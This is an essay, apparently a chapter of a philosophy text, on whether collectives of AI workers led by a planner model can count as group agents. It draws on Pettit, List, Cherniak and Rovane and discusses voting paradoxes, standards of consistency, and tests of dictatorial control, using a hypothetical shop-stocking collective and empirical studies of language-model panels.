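People whose majority views are inconsistent don't always have to resolve the inconsistency. Townsend imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two want the diving shown in place of one of them, but two want to keep *Game of Thrones* and two want to keep *Mad Men*. The viewers just disagree, and the station has to decide the schedule. If the viewers bought the station together, they would have to decide it themselves. Pettit can explain this difference without assuming a group agent, because each new owner would intend that they run the station together,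 and their inconsistent votes would make that harder.

Pettit holds that individuals can act jointly to set up the procedures that make them a group agent. Townsend sees a difficulty in the next step, reasoning for the group. This means serving as part of the group's machinery, and he doubts that people can intend to do that as agents. He compares it to wanting to discover by accident that your partner is having an affair, which you can hope for but can't set out to do. He tentatively suggests that other people's recognition helps to make a group an agent, much as trusting people can help to make them trustworthy.

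Pettit can reply that members only have to go along knowingly with the group's requirements. B can vote, accept that the result failed the consistency check, and vote again, all as its own actions and without intending to be part of a larger mind. An AI collective avoids the puzzle more simply, since a developer can write the check before the workers start, just as the robot at the table was built by someone else.

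### When language models vote

The theorem applies to an AI collective when several members judge connected questions and a rule combines their answers. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) finds that most systems in which language models debate decide by majority vote, judge, or consensus. A judge who decides alone avoids the dilemma, but the members' judgments then don't count equally. Consensus avoids it if the models agree, but otherwise leaves the question open. Majority voting can face the dilemma when the models vote on each question separately.

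Models can also vote on whole sets of answers, which Dietrich and List call the global plurality rule. The winning set is always one that some member submitted, so it is consistent if that member's answers are. In the table above, the vote is a tie because each worker submits a different set, but a larger panel would often have a winner.

The theorem doesn't show how often votes will conflict. Suppose each of the three workers is equally likely to say yes or no to *p* and to *q*, and all the answers are independent. The majorities conflict only when one worker accepts both propositions, another accepts only *p*, and the third accepts only *q*, which happens in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9% of cases. If the workers always gave the same answers as each other, the majorities would never conflict.

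Language models tend to make the same mistakes, which should make conflicts rarer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. To estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth, Kohli used the formula

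*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. In the main test *φ* was 0.391, so nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time in that test, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. In two other tests the best member beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved. So a panel of similar models may seldom contradict itself, but it may add little to one good model's answers.

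Voting can also discard the one answer that was right. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies cases in which the evidence conflicts and a language model should say so instead of choosing a side. It examined 27 errors by panels of three models. In 14 of them, all three models made the same mistake, but in the other 13, one model noticed the conflict and the other two outvoted it.

Discussion can produce more accurate group judgments than averaging members' separate answers. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) asked three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to estimate the number of disks in a jar. The models then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. The squared error of the agreed estimates (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.164, compared with 0.195 for the average of the same models' first estimates.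 When each model then answered again by itself, the error of these individual estimates was 0.159, down from 0.230 before the discussion. Seeing the others' estimates without discussing them helped less, and groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion.

That is encouraging for the discussion stage of a straw vote, but the questions had correct answers and the groups were told to seek consensus. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) studied value-laden questions with no agreed answer. Groups of language models had about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, but deliberation moved their views further apart, while it brought people's views closer together. Discussion may therefore increase disagreement in a collective that relies on it to align its members' views.

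*Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) treats accuracy, dependence between voters and logical coherence as separate criteria for collective decisions. The experiments with judges and jars concern the first two. Because they collected one answer at a time, they can't show how often language models that vote on connected questions produce an inconsistent set of answers.

The theorem does not apply to the original stock-keeping arrangement, in which the workers report different facts and the planner decides alone. If the planner believes that demand will rise and that the supplier will be late but denies that both will happen, the error is in its own reasoning, not in how the collective combines votes. The dilemma would return if the planner asked all three workers every question and adopted the majority answer to each, unless it compared the answers before ordering any kettles.

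## How much inconsistency an agent can have

Suppose the planner adopts the majority answer to each question without comparing the answers, and the collective ends up with inconsistent beliefs. This alone shouldn't disqualify the collective as an agent, since people hold inconsistent beliefs all the time. But there must be some limit to how many contradictions an agent can hold, or straw votes and consistency checks would be pointless.

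### Three kinds of standard

Pettit holds agents to three kinds of rational standards. Attitude-to-fact standards require beliefs to fit the evidence. Attitude-to-attitude standards require beliefs and goals to fit one another, which rules out believing both a claim and its opposite, or intending two things that can't both be done. Attitude-to-action standards require the agent to do what its beliefs and goals call for.

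The stock-keepers could fail any one of these and meet the other two. Kettles come in boxes of six, so if a scan shows 15 boxes and the first worker writes "kettles: 15", the entry is 75 too low, even if it agrees with everything else in the shared memory. Or the second worker may write that the main supplier delivers in two days, while the third writes, after a refused order, that it has closed down. Those entries conflict whichever is true. Or every entry may be correct and the plan may be to buy 70 kettles, but the third worker buys 70 toasters.

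True beliefs can't contradict one another, so an agent with inconsistent beliefs must have at least one false belief, even if nobody can tell which. But consistent beliefs can also be false. A collective that misread every box in the warehouse could have consistent counts and still let the shelves run empty.

Pettit thinks that satisfying these standards makes a system a better agent, but a system can be an agent without satisfying them perfectly. The robot at the table, for example, is an agent even though it sometimes makes mistakes. Still, a system that hardly ever met the standards would not be forming beliefs or pursuing goals at all, so there must be some threshold. Pettit admits that he has nothing to say about where it is.

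### Why nobody is perfectly consistent

In *Minimal Rationality*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1981) argued that most philosophers had set the standard for rationality far too high. Many assumed that a believer draws every useful conclusion from its beliefs and removes every inconsistency. No finite creature can do this, and Cherniak thought that even a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy would fail.

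The usual way to illustrate how hard it is to check beliefs for consistency is with a truth table, which lists every way a set of propositions could be true or false. The table has two rows for one proposition, four for two, and 2<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* independent propositions. Beliefs built from those propositions are consistent if at least one row makes them all true, and in the worst case one has to check every row. A computer that checked a billion rows per second would take about 18 minutes for 40 propositions, more than 36 years for 60, and about 40 trillion years for 100.

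The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* takes an example with 140 beliefs from Cherniak's later book. Testing them for consistency would require about 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup> checks, which would take an extremely fast supercomputer 20 billion years. The entry describes these as checks of pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The larger number is 2<sup>140</sup>, the number of rows in the truth table. Checking every pair would be easy, but it would miss some inconsistencies. The shared memory might hold "if kettles run short, the café will cancel its order", "kettles will run short" and "the café will not cancel its order". Any two of these can be true together, but not all three.

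Truth tables are also the slowest way to look for a contradiction. Good software skips most of the rows, because it can rule out a whole group of them as soon as one belief comes out false. Whether any method is fast in every case depends on whether P equals NP, that is, whether computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists this as an open problem. But many contradictions are easy to find. A short script could search the shop's memory for products with two different counts, so limited resources don't excuse the stock-keepers for believing that the same shelf holds both 12 kettles and 40.

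Cherniak argued in 1981, without relying on the truth table, that much of mathematics would be trivial for an agent able to remove every inconsistency. People can accept the axioms of arithmetic all their lives without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture follows from them, and we still say they accept the axioms. Aiming for perfect consistency would also be irrational, since there are usually better uses of one's time. If the planner compared every new entry with every combination of old ones, it would not finish checking before all the kettles were sold.

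Sometimes an agent seems better off with an inconsistent set of beliefs. In the preface paradox, an author who believes every sentence in a book may also reasonably believe that the book contains a mistake. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, observes that how reasonable this is depends on how many beliefs are involved. It is absurd to say "One of these is false: *p*" when *p* is the only item on the list, but the same remark is almost certainly right when the list includes everything a person believes.

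Suppose the shared memory holds 1,000 counts, and past audits found that about one in 50 was wrong. The planner adds a note that some of the counts are wrong. The counts and the note can't all be true, but the note is well supported and gives the planner a reason to keep recounting. Deleting it would make the memory more consistent but the collective worse at its job. So becoming more consistent can make an agent worse at its job when it has to give up a well-supported belief.

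### Why some consistency is needed

The assent theory, as Cherniak calls it, is at the other extreme and sets no standard at all. It holds that people believe whatever statements they would affirm, so they could affirm any number of contradictions, draw no conclusions and never act on what they affirm, and still count as believers.

Inconsistency is a problem because we use beliefs to predict what people will do. In a story that Cherniak retells, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that an opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and the opponent runs straight to the hiding place. Holmes could predict this because she wanted to keep the photograph and believed that fire would destroy it. If she had been just as likely to believe that fire was harmless to photographs, and to act on that, he could not have predicted what she would do.

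Suppose someone has read the shop collective's whole shared memory and has to predict, for each of 1,000 products, whether the collective will order more today. She is always right when the entries for a product agree, but can only toss a coin when they conflict about whether the stock is too low. If 10 products have conflicting entries, she can expect to get 995 predictions right. With 200 such products she would get about 900 right, and if every product had conflicting entries, about 500, as many as she would get without reading the memory.

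Her success declines steadily, and no particular number of conflicts marks the point where the entries stop being beliefs. Cherniak accepts this vagueness. Under his minimal consistency condition, an agent need only eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arise in its beliefs. He compares vague standards to a warning that an antique chair is fragile, which can be useful even if nobody has measured how much weight the chair will bear.

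Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of any standard below perfection. Cherniak's answer is the psychology of the particular agent. We expect people to draw easy conclusions more often than hard ones, and we count it against them when they miss something obvious. The standard for an AI collective would similarly depend on what its models find easy and what its organisation lets them see. But this approach could excuse too much. If no worker could ever read another's entries, the collective could not compare them, but that seems a reason to doubt that it is a single believer rather than a reason to excuse its inconsistency.

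The minimal standard also matters to realists like List. Cherniak notes that if only perfectly rational systems could have beliefs, nobody would really have any, and talk about people's beliefs would be at best a useful myth. So anyone who thinks that firms and AI collectives literally have beliefs needs a standard that flawed systems can meet.

### Where the line might go

One could require consistency only among the beliefs that bear on the action an agent is now taking, and allow any amount of inconsistency among the rest.

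Suppose a publisher's editors believe that a cookbook will be finished in March, while its sales department believes that it will be ready in February and has told the bookshops so. The disagreement does little harm for weeks, until the publisher has to book a printer and both beliefs bear on the choice of date. If it books February, it fails the test. But a firm that makes one bad booking is surely still an agent, so the test is too strict if a single failure rules out agency.

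Cherniak's work on memory suggests a milder version. People can think about only a few things at once, and he argues that we hold the beliefs someone is currently thinking about to a higher standard than those stored in memory. In one of his examples, Smith lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. He knows that flames ignite petrol and that the match has a flame, but his memory groups matches with lighting, so he never connects the two beliefs. We still accept that he holds both, even though both are relevant to his action. If he had been thinking of both and still saw no danger, we would wonder whether he understood them.

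The shared memory resembles Smith's long-term memory, and a model can use only the entries in its context. If the planner looks up delivery times, finds only the note that the main supplier delivers in two days, and orders from that supplier, it makes the same kind of mistake as Smith. If it also finds the note that the supplier has closed, and orders anyway without checking, we have much more reason to doubt that the collective believes either note.

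Groups complicate this because several members can be thinking at once. The second worker may be comparing the supplier's prices while the third is reading the supplier's closure notice. Both beliefs are then active in the collective, but nobody can compare them. A higher standard for active beliefs makes sense only when both are active in one member or some procedure compares them.

A more lenient standard would allow contradictions as long as they stayed in separate domains. Cherniak thinks that human memory has to be divided into compartments because nobody could search all of it every time, so people miss connections between compartments. Years before penicillin was discovered, many microbiologists knew that moulds left clear spots in their bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot meant the bacteria weren't growing. They seem to have regarded the moulds as contamination, and didn't consider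 that a mould might be releasing something that killed bacteria.

The publisher does well by this test while the editors and the sales staff do their separate jobs, but the booking involves both departments. The stock-keepers do worse, because their conflicting notes are about the same supplier and the same kettles. The domains have to match a real division in what the group does, so that decisions seldom draw on more than one. Otherwise a collective could make any contradiction count as harmless by keeping each worker's notes in a separate file and calling each file a domain. But if no decision ever drew on two domains, it would be more natural to speak of two agents than of one agent with inconsistent beliefs.

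An agent might instead be allowed any contradiction that it would repair after noticing it. This is close to Cherniak's condition, which also concerns what the agent would do. The publisher meets this standard if a meeting about the printer brings out the two dates and somebody has the authority to choose one. The stock-keepers meet it if the planner finds both notes and has a worker phone the supplier. The repair has to follow the evidence. Deleting the newer note would also remove the contradiction, but the collective would go on ordering from a company that no longer exists.

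But a group that never noticed a contradiction would pass this test without repairing anything. Cherniak thinks a creature whose stored beliefs came to mind at random wouldn't count as having them, because its actions would have so little to do with them. Its memory searches needn't be perfect, but they must do better than chance at finding what is relevant. He adds that contradictory beliefs are always relevant to each other, whatever else the agent cares about.

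The most plausible threshold is that a group notices contradictions more often than chance would allow, especially when they affect what it is about to do, and usually repairs those it notices. How often it must repair them remains open, and probably depends on the group. Being ready to repair contradictions is also part of how a group regulates itself, which matters for whether it is a person.

### How consistent language models are

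The members of an AI collective may themselves be inconsistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for inconsistency in AI models' preferences. They drew pairs from a list of 500 possible outcomes and asked a model which outcome in each pair it preferred, repeating each question and presenting the pair in both orders. Then they tested how well the choices could be explained by assigning each outcome a utility, with some random variation.

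Larger models' choices fitted better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle. If a model tossed a coin for each pair, a quarter of the sets would produce one, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Donald Davidson doubted that we could make sense of a person with cyclic preferences. Cherniak replied that people sometimes have them, so on this measure the largest models are well within what he would tolerate.

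*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found much less stability in models' answers to the surveys that researchers use to find out which culture's values a model shares. Changing the question format changed the answers a great deal, and a model's agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Mazeika and colleagues combined the answers from both orders. If a model always picked whichever outcome came first, its answers would split evenly, and they would count it as indifferent between the two. This is a sensible way to find a stable preference in noisy answers. However, a planner choosing a supplier may ask only once, and its choices could be coherent on average even if a single choice depended on which supplier's name came first. By Pettit's standards, the averages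 are evidence about the planner's goals, but reliability also concerns the single choice. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and current ones may be more consistent.

For a collective that keeps its beliefs in files, the ability to notice when two texts conflict may matter more. Even the single agent in Zhang and colleagues' audit missed most of the planted conflicts, and a planner that reads its collective's memory has much the same task.

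Asking about a contradiction can also make it disappear. Cherniak's 1983 paper describes experiments by the psychologist William McGuire, who found that people's beliefs became more consistent after they simply stated them. McGuire called this the Socratic effect. If an auditor asks the planner in one message whether the main supplier is open and how fast it delivers, the planner may notice and fix a contradiction that it would have missed in ordinary work. The auditor would get a fairer picture by asking the two questions in separate sessions or by watching the orders.

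### What goes wrong in teams of models

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied failures in seven popular systems in which several language models work together, such as ChatDev, which gives the models the roles of staff at a software company. They listed 14 kinds of failure after closely reading 150 records of these systems at work. Human annotators who applied the list agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The researchers then used the list on more than 1,600 records.

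The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups: faults in the design of the system, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the results. The groups don't correspond neatly to Pettit's standards, but some individual failures do. A team that declares a program finished after a careless check has a belief that doesn't fit the evidence. When one agent ignores what another has told it, the team may end up with conflicting attitudes.

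The list also includes a mismatch between reasoning and action, where an agent decides on one step and then takes another. This made up about 13% of the failures. The member clearly breaches the attitude-to-action standard, but the collective may not. If the third worker reasons that it should buy kettles and then buys toasters, the collective has breached the standard too, because the worker was carrying out the collective's plan. If the worker decides to double-check a price and forgets, the collective may have had no attitude about double-checking. And if the planner notices the toasters and cancels the order within the hour, the lapse has done little damage to the group's rationality.

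Records of failure can't show how rational a team is overall, since they don't count the contradictions that a team avoided or repaired. They also leave open whether a single model would have failed in the same way. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose to settle that second question with a ratio:

Γ = Φ<sub>M</sub> / Φ<sub>S</sub>

Here Φ<sub>M</sub> is the team's performance, and Φ<sub>S</sub> is the best a single agent can do with the same total resources. If the team completes 60 tasks out of 100 and the single agent completes 50 on the same budget, Γ is 1.2, and working together has helped. Without the equal budget, a team might look better only because it used more computing. Fan and colleagues also cite findings that a team's performance can level off or fall when it has too many agents, because the agents overload one another with information.

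A team's Γ doesn't show whether the team is consistent. Coordination takes effort even when everyone agrees, so a consistent team can have a low Γ. Four stock-keepers might also reach a high Γ by finding bargains that no single agent could, while filling the shared memory with contradictions about products that nobody buys. But information overload is a reason to doubt that more members will make a group more rational, because every new worker adds entries that may conflict with the old ones, and the planner doesn't get any better at comparing them.

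### Consistent groups with inconsistent members

Majority voting can make a group inconsistent even when each member is consistent. This can also happen without a vote. If the second worker checked the main supplier's delivery times on Monday and the third learnt of the closure on Thursday, their notes contradict each other even though neither worker has contradicted itself.

A group can also be more consistent than its members. Suppose all three workers accept that demand will rise and that the supplier will be late, but deny that both will happen. Each worker is inconsistent, and a majority vote on all three questions would make the group inconsistent too. Premise-based voting would avoid this, because the workers would vote only on the first two questions and the group would derive its answer to the third from the results.

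The collective could also use the method Mazeika and colleagues used to look for stable preferences. The planner could ask two workers to choose between the same suppliers, listed in opposite orders, and treat the choice as settled only if they agree. A worker that always picks the first name could not then choose the supplier by itself.

To find out whether a group is more consistent than its members, an auditor would have to look at its conduct as well as its records. Software could keep the records consistent by rejecting every entry that conflicted with an older one, while a worker ignored those records when placing orders. One way to test conduct is to give each worker, in separate sessions, a series of choices between two suppliers and count the cycles, in which the worker chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The auditor then arranges for the whole collective to face the same choices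 in its ordinary work and counts the cycles in its orders. If the workers' choices form cycles in 10 of 100 sets of three suppliers and the collective's in only one, the collective is more consistent than its members on these questions.

The auditor should then replace the workers one at a time. If the collective's orders stay consistent whichever worker is replaced, the consistency probably comes from its organisation. If the orders become erratic when one particular worker is replaced, the collective may have been consistent only because that worker was.

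## Groups ruled by one member and AI collectives led by a planner

The simplest way to make a group consistent is to let one consistent member decide everything. Suppose the shop's owner makes worker B's answer final on every question. The group then expects higher demand and a punctual supplier, as B does. A and C can still answer, but their answers don't affect the group's.

The group uses a dictatorial procedure, in which its attitudes are always those of one fixed member. The procedure escapes the impossibility theorem by giving up only anonymity. If A and B swapped all their answers, the group would start to expect a late delivery.

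A member can also agree with the group every time without being its dictator. If B's opinions are usually in the middle of the range, for example, B will usually be in the majority. To tell the difference, an auditor could change B's answers while A and C keep theirs, and then change A's and C's while B keeps its own. If B is a dictator, only changes to B's answers will change the group's.

This kind of consistency raises a new doubt, because if the group can't think anything that B doesn't, B may be the agent and the others only its tools.

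### Hobbes's spokesperson

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that a group could become an agent by letting one person speak for it. In Pettit's retelling, the members establish a spokesperson, who decides what the group aims at and takes to be true, revises both when necessary, and assigns members tasks that serve those aims. Hobbes's examples are a commonwealth and a company of merchants.

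The governor of such a company might announce that it will trade in pepper, which is cheapest in a certain port. With what Pettit calls hands-on control, the governor also tells the company's buyer in that port when to buy and how much. With arm's-length control, the governor lets the buyer follow a standing rule, such as buying whenever the price falls below a set level, and steps in only if something goes wrong.

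Pettit finds the model instructive because it shows that a group needs a voice its members can follow. But he also finds it misleading, because one might describe the result as an individual agent, the governor, who has gained power by getting other people to pursue his desires according to his picture of the world. On that description, the company is not a further agent.

Pettit contrasts ready-made voices with constructed ones. The governor's opinions exist before the company adopts them, so the company takes them "off the rack". Pettit says a simple majority vote also gives a group a ready-made voice, because the members' separate opinions fix the result in advance. A group that resolves conflicts by a straw vote has to construct its voice. He concludes that any group agent has to make up its own mind as it goes along.

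Taken strictly, that would exclude the merchants. But Pettit also thinks that a group will have beliefs nobody has voiced for it, whether one person or a procedure provides its voice. So he seems to leave open whether a group with a single spokesperson is an agent. He only warns that there may be a simpler way to describe it.

### Redundant realism

In their 2011 book, List and Pettit make a similar complaint about Hobbes's theory. Townsend quotes them as calling it a "redundant realism", because all its claims about a group agent are "already expressible in individual-level language". The theory is realist because it implies that group agents exist, but redundant because we could stop mentioning them and lose nothing. We could say that the governor wants pepper and the merchants go along, instead of saying that the company wants pepper.

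List and Pettit also reject the opposite extreme, which they trace to Hegel's influence. On that view, some force beyond the individuals animates a group and gives it a single centre of agency. They aim for an account in which group agents are neither redundant nor mysterious.

List and Pettit's remarks on dictatorship are less decisive. In a master's thesis on their theory, Pantoulas reports that they treat it as a degenerate case and as an unattractive way around the theorem, partly because it is undemocratic. But a degenerate case can still be a case, as a circle with a radius of zero is a degenerate circle. In a passage that Pantoulas quotes, List and Pettit write that a group agent has representational and motivational states and the capacity to process them, "however this is achieved", and rule by one member seems to be one way of achieving it.

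Kang (2015), in *Can Groups Be Agents?*, separates the claim in their account that groups can be agents from the claim that group agents are autonomous. The charge of redundancy is about autonomy. A company might meet the three conditions for agency and still lack autonomy because its attitudes reduce so easily to the governor's.

Kang reports that the philosopher Kurt Sylvan made the same charge against List and Pettit themselves. Sylvan accepted that group agents are real but argued that the groups' beliefs reduce to patterns in what the members accept. List and Pettit replied that a group can produce a belief in many ways, and that the members accept it only after the group has produced it. This reply works better for a committee than for the merchants, who accept a belief only after the governor has formed it. Saying that the governor believes it and the others go along therefore describes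 the merchants' belief completely.

### What a ruler doesn't decide

One reason to count a ruled group as an agent anyway is that the office can outlast its holder. Suppose the governor dies in winter and a new one takes over in spring. In the meantime, the group's ships still sail and its debts are still due. If the old governor was the agent, then one agent has died and another has taken over its resources, even though the group carried on throughout.

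That description is fair if the new governor can switch the company from pepper to whaling on his first day. If a charter commits the company to pepper, we can naturally say that the company has wanted pepper all along. But then the old governor was never a dictator about pepper, because the company would have kept trading it even if he had preferred whaling. A permanent office supports group agency only where it limits what its holder can decide.

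The members also contribute information and judgment. The governor has never seen the port and relies on the buyer's letters. This alone does little to show that the company's beliefs differ from the governor's, because an astronomer relies on a telescope too. Unlike a telescope, the buyer decides what counts as good pepper and which rumours to report. But if the governor then adopts whatever the buyer says, the company's beliefs are still the governor's, however much the buyer has shaped them. They differ only if the company acts on a judgment of the buyer's that the governor hasn't adopted.

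A group can have attitudes its ruler lacks when its routines run without the ruler. Pettit notes that under arm's-length control, we have to infer the group's more specific attitudes from its behaviour, because the spokesperson has voiced only the general ones. The buyer may hear at night that the price has dropped and buy 200 sacks before the governor knows. The company intended to buy those sacks, while the governor intended only that people follow the rule.

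The buyer must tell good pepper from bad and decide whether the news is true. A sceptic could compare the buyer to a trap that catches foxes while the trapper sleeps, since nobody thinks the trapper and the trap form a group agent, but the trap has nothing to work out. The case for a group agent is therefore strongest when the ruler leaves the members something to decide, which is also when the group is least like a dictatorship.

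### Employees, ants and worker models

Whether the workers in an AI collective are members or tools might also depend on what they understand. Pettit says that each insect in an ant or bee colony is an agent but has no more discretion over what it does for the colony than a cell has over what it does for a body. He adds that a flock of birds may forage together just because each bird flies towards any food it detects and stays close to its neighbours. He assumes that people can't form a group agent in this automatic way.

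Pettit asks people to acquiesce knowingly, which includes accepting that others will play their parts. Their acquiescence need be intentional only in a weak sense. In Pettit's example, a climber foresees that a dangerous mountain will put his health at risk, regrets this, and climbs it anyway, so he risks his health knowingly but not deliberately. A clerk who cares only about her wages can belong to a company in the same way, provided she foresees that her work will contribute to what the company does. Pettit thinks we would hardly call her a member if she didn't foresee this.

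A worker model could resemble either the clerk or the ant, depending on what the planner tells it. If the third worker reads "order 70 kettles, because we are below the minimum", it has enough information to foresee the effect on the shop. An auditor could check whether it uses this information by showing it that a delivery has just arrived and seeing whether it questions the order. If the planner sends only a web form and the numbers to type in, the same model is like the ant in that it can't tell whether it is stocking a shop, testing a website or helping with a fraud.

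This difference matters more for membership than for agency, since even a colony of uncomprehending insects can pursue goals. But the comparison with insects doesn't remove the doubt about planners, because Pettit explains a colony's behaviour as the combined effect of many insects' actions, whereas in a collective led by a planner, one member may make all the decisions. Even workers who understood the shop perfectly could be instruments if nothing they thought ever affected what the collective did.

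### Testing a planner's collective

An auditor of the stock-keepers could look for an attitude that the collective has and the planner lacks. Suppose the planner believes that the main supplier is open, but the third worker discovers that it has closed, writes this in the shared memory, and buys from another supplier under a standing permission. Until the planner reads the memory, the collective is acting on a belief that the planner would deny. The planner's goals can also differ from the collective's. The planner might prefer to stock only 20 kettles, but still keep 40 because that is the minimum on file.

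A mere slip doesn't count. If the third worker buys toasters by mistake, the collective hasn't come to want toasters.

The auditor could also check whether workers can refuse an instruction, correct it, or act unasked. If the planner asks for 700 kettles when it means 70, a worker that places the order without comment is behaving like a tool. But a web form that rejects any quantity above 500 would also stop the order, without understanding anything about the shop. To distinguish a worker that objects from such a form, the owner could raise the shop's maximum from 120 to 1,000. The worker should then let the order through, while the form will still reject it.

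A worker that refuses to write false reviews of a rival's kettles may be following a standard from its training that has nothing to do with the shop. The refusal is evidence that the worker is more than a tool, but it doesn't show that the four systems together are an agent.

To test whether the goal depends on the planner, the auditor could replace the planner with another company's model that has access to the shared memory but not to the old planner's private notes. If the collective still keeps between 40 and 120 kettles, its goal wasn't only the old planner's. This result can show that the agent isn't one particular planner, but not that the workers are part of the agent. For example, a shopkeeper could leave her successor a notebook of stock levels and a telephone. The goal would outlast her, but that wouldn't make the telephone a member of a group.

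A worker's own beliefs are better evidence that it belongs to the collective. After many deliveries, a worker may have learnt that a supplier promises two days and takes four. If it only recommends the other supplier, the planner chooses that one without knowing why. The belief counts towards membership only if the worker formed it from evidence and it affects what the collective does. Holding information the planner lacks isn't enough, since a price list can also contain things the planner hasn't read.

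### Function calls, full agents and a rota

In the simplest arrangement, each worker is a fixed function that the planner calls. The planner sends "kettles" to one function and gets back 12, then sends a supplier's name and a quantity to another, which places the order. The functions have no beliefs of their own and can refuse only what they were programmed to refuse. The collective's attitudes are the planner's, so the system is one agent with tools, even if a diagram of it shows four boxes. A function that reordered stock every night would act without the planner, but only in the way the trap does, because it would have nothing to work out.

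However, the same kind of call could go to a language model that spends an hour comparing suppliers before it returns a name, so the format of the call doesn't settle the matter.

Workers of that kind don't necessarily make the collective a group agent. Hobbes's merchants are full agents too, and Pettit still allows that their company may be only an empowered governor. The workers' abilities have to make a difference to the collective's attitudes. If the planner must approve every order and never reads objections, the workers could notice all of its mistakes and change nothing. If an objection from the second worker suspends an order until the planner answers it, the workers have some influence, although the planner could still dismiss every objection. If the planner can't overrule the second worker about which suppliers are reliable, it no longer dictates what the collective believes about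 them.

That makes the procedure non-dictatorial, since a dictator settles every question, but the collective may still not be worth treating as an agent. If the workers decide only which kind of cardboard box to use, "the planner and its tools" still describes nearly everything that happens. That description becomes less accurate as the workers settle more of the questions that matter to the shop.

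Suppose instead that the four systems take turns as planner, changing every day. The procedure is dictatorial each day but not over the week, because no single member decides throughout. If each new planner can rewrite the stock levels and cancel the previous day's orders, the shop has a succession of rulers. But if they must all keep the levels and honour the open orders, each change of planner repeats the replacement test, and a goal that lasts all week belongs to no single planner.

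### Why good predictions don't settle it

Suppose the same planner rules every day and always orders enough to bring the stock to 80 kettles. An observer who treats the collective as a single agent that wants 80 kettles in stock will predict every order correctly. Now suppose a random draw picks one of three planners each morning, and they like to bring the stock to 50, 80 and 110 kettles respectively. The best single guess is 80, which is wrong by 30 on two days out of three, so the average error is 20 kettles.

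The lottery gives each planner an equal chance to decide, but it makes the collective look much less like a single agent. The simulated countries of Jørgensen and colleagues had the same problem when the deciding citizen was chosen by lot. A group with a fixed dictator passes a behavioural test for stable preferences because the dictator's own preferences are stable. So the group that does best on the test may be the one where there seems to be the least need to posit a group agent.

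Better predictions wouldn't settle whether the agent is the collective or the planner. "The collective wants 80 kettles" and "the planner wants 80 kettles and has three workers to get them" predict the same orders, including after a supplier closes or sales double. In the comparison that Jørgensen and colleagues propose, the simple model has one player with the same options and utilities in either case, so the mathematics doesn't determine whether to label that player "the planner" or "the collective".

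An auditor who can inspect the collective's internal workings can learn whether the planner is a dictator. It is one if changing its preferences always changes the orders and changing the workers' preferences never does. This finding doesn't refute the claim that the collective is an agent whose attitudes come from its planner. An interpretivist might accept both descriptions, since they predict equally well. The finding counts more strongly against group agency for a realist who follows List, because List accepts group agents where explanations need them, and here we can explain every order by mentioning only the planner.

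### One point of view

Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, starts from how reflective agents deliberate. These agents are committed to deciding based on everything they think, which involves resolving conflicts among their beliefs and values, identifying their options, and working out what follows from all their thoughts together. They often fall short of this and may act without deliberating at all, but they can then criticise themselves for the failure. The thoughts an agent is committed to taking into account make up its point of view.

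Such a point of view can extend over several people. When Robert Oppenheimer directed the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, General Groves wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security. Oppenheimer insisted that they meet, and told them to work out together what all their findings meant rather than arrive with conclusions to defend. Rovane regards the project as a single agent, whose point of view consisted of everything the scientists brought forward.

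Her other example comes from her philosophy department at Columbia, which had to decide what to require of doctoral students. She wanted no standard requirement beyond the dissertation, and if she had been dictator she would have set her colleagues' other concerns aside. Instead she helped weigh them. For instance, foreign languages would give students access to more research, but only if students learned them to a high level, which would take time away from philosophy.

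She doesn't think a vote could have done the same job. If people vote the same way for different reasons, the department has no reason of its own, and the director of graduate studies could tell students only that a majority had wanted the rules. She therefore finds it odd that List and Pettit first show how voting fails and then try to repair it, instead of asking how individual agents manage to be rational.

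Oppenheimer led the project without dictating its conclusions, and a planner might do the same. It could even do all the reasoning itself. Rovane accepts that a single scientist could in principle have thought every thought in the project's deliberations. She also says some of her own thinking in department meetings belonged to the department's point of view rather than hers. So it matters which considerations a planner reasons from. If it weighs everything the workers have put in the shared memory, including things it would otherwise ignore, its reasoning may belong to the collective.

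On Rovane's account, this also changes the members. The thoughts she contributes to the department no longer belong to her personal point of view, which becomes smaller than a whole human being's. She thinks List and Pettit are mistaken that people remain complete agents in their own right when they join a group. She concludes that nature doesn't fix the boundaries of any agent, and that agents exist only through effort and will. A worker model that begins each task with only its instructions may have little separate point of view to give up.

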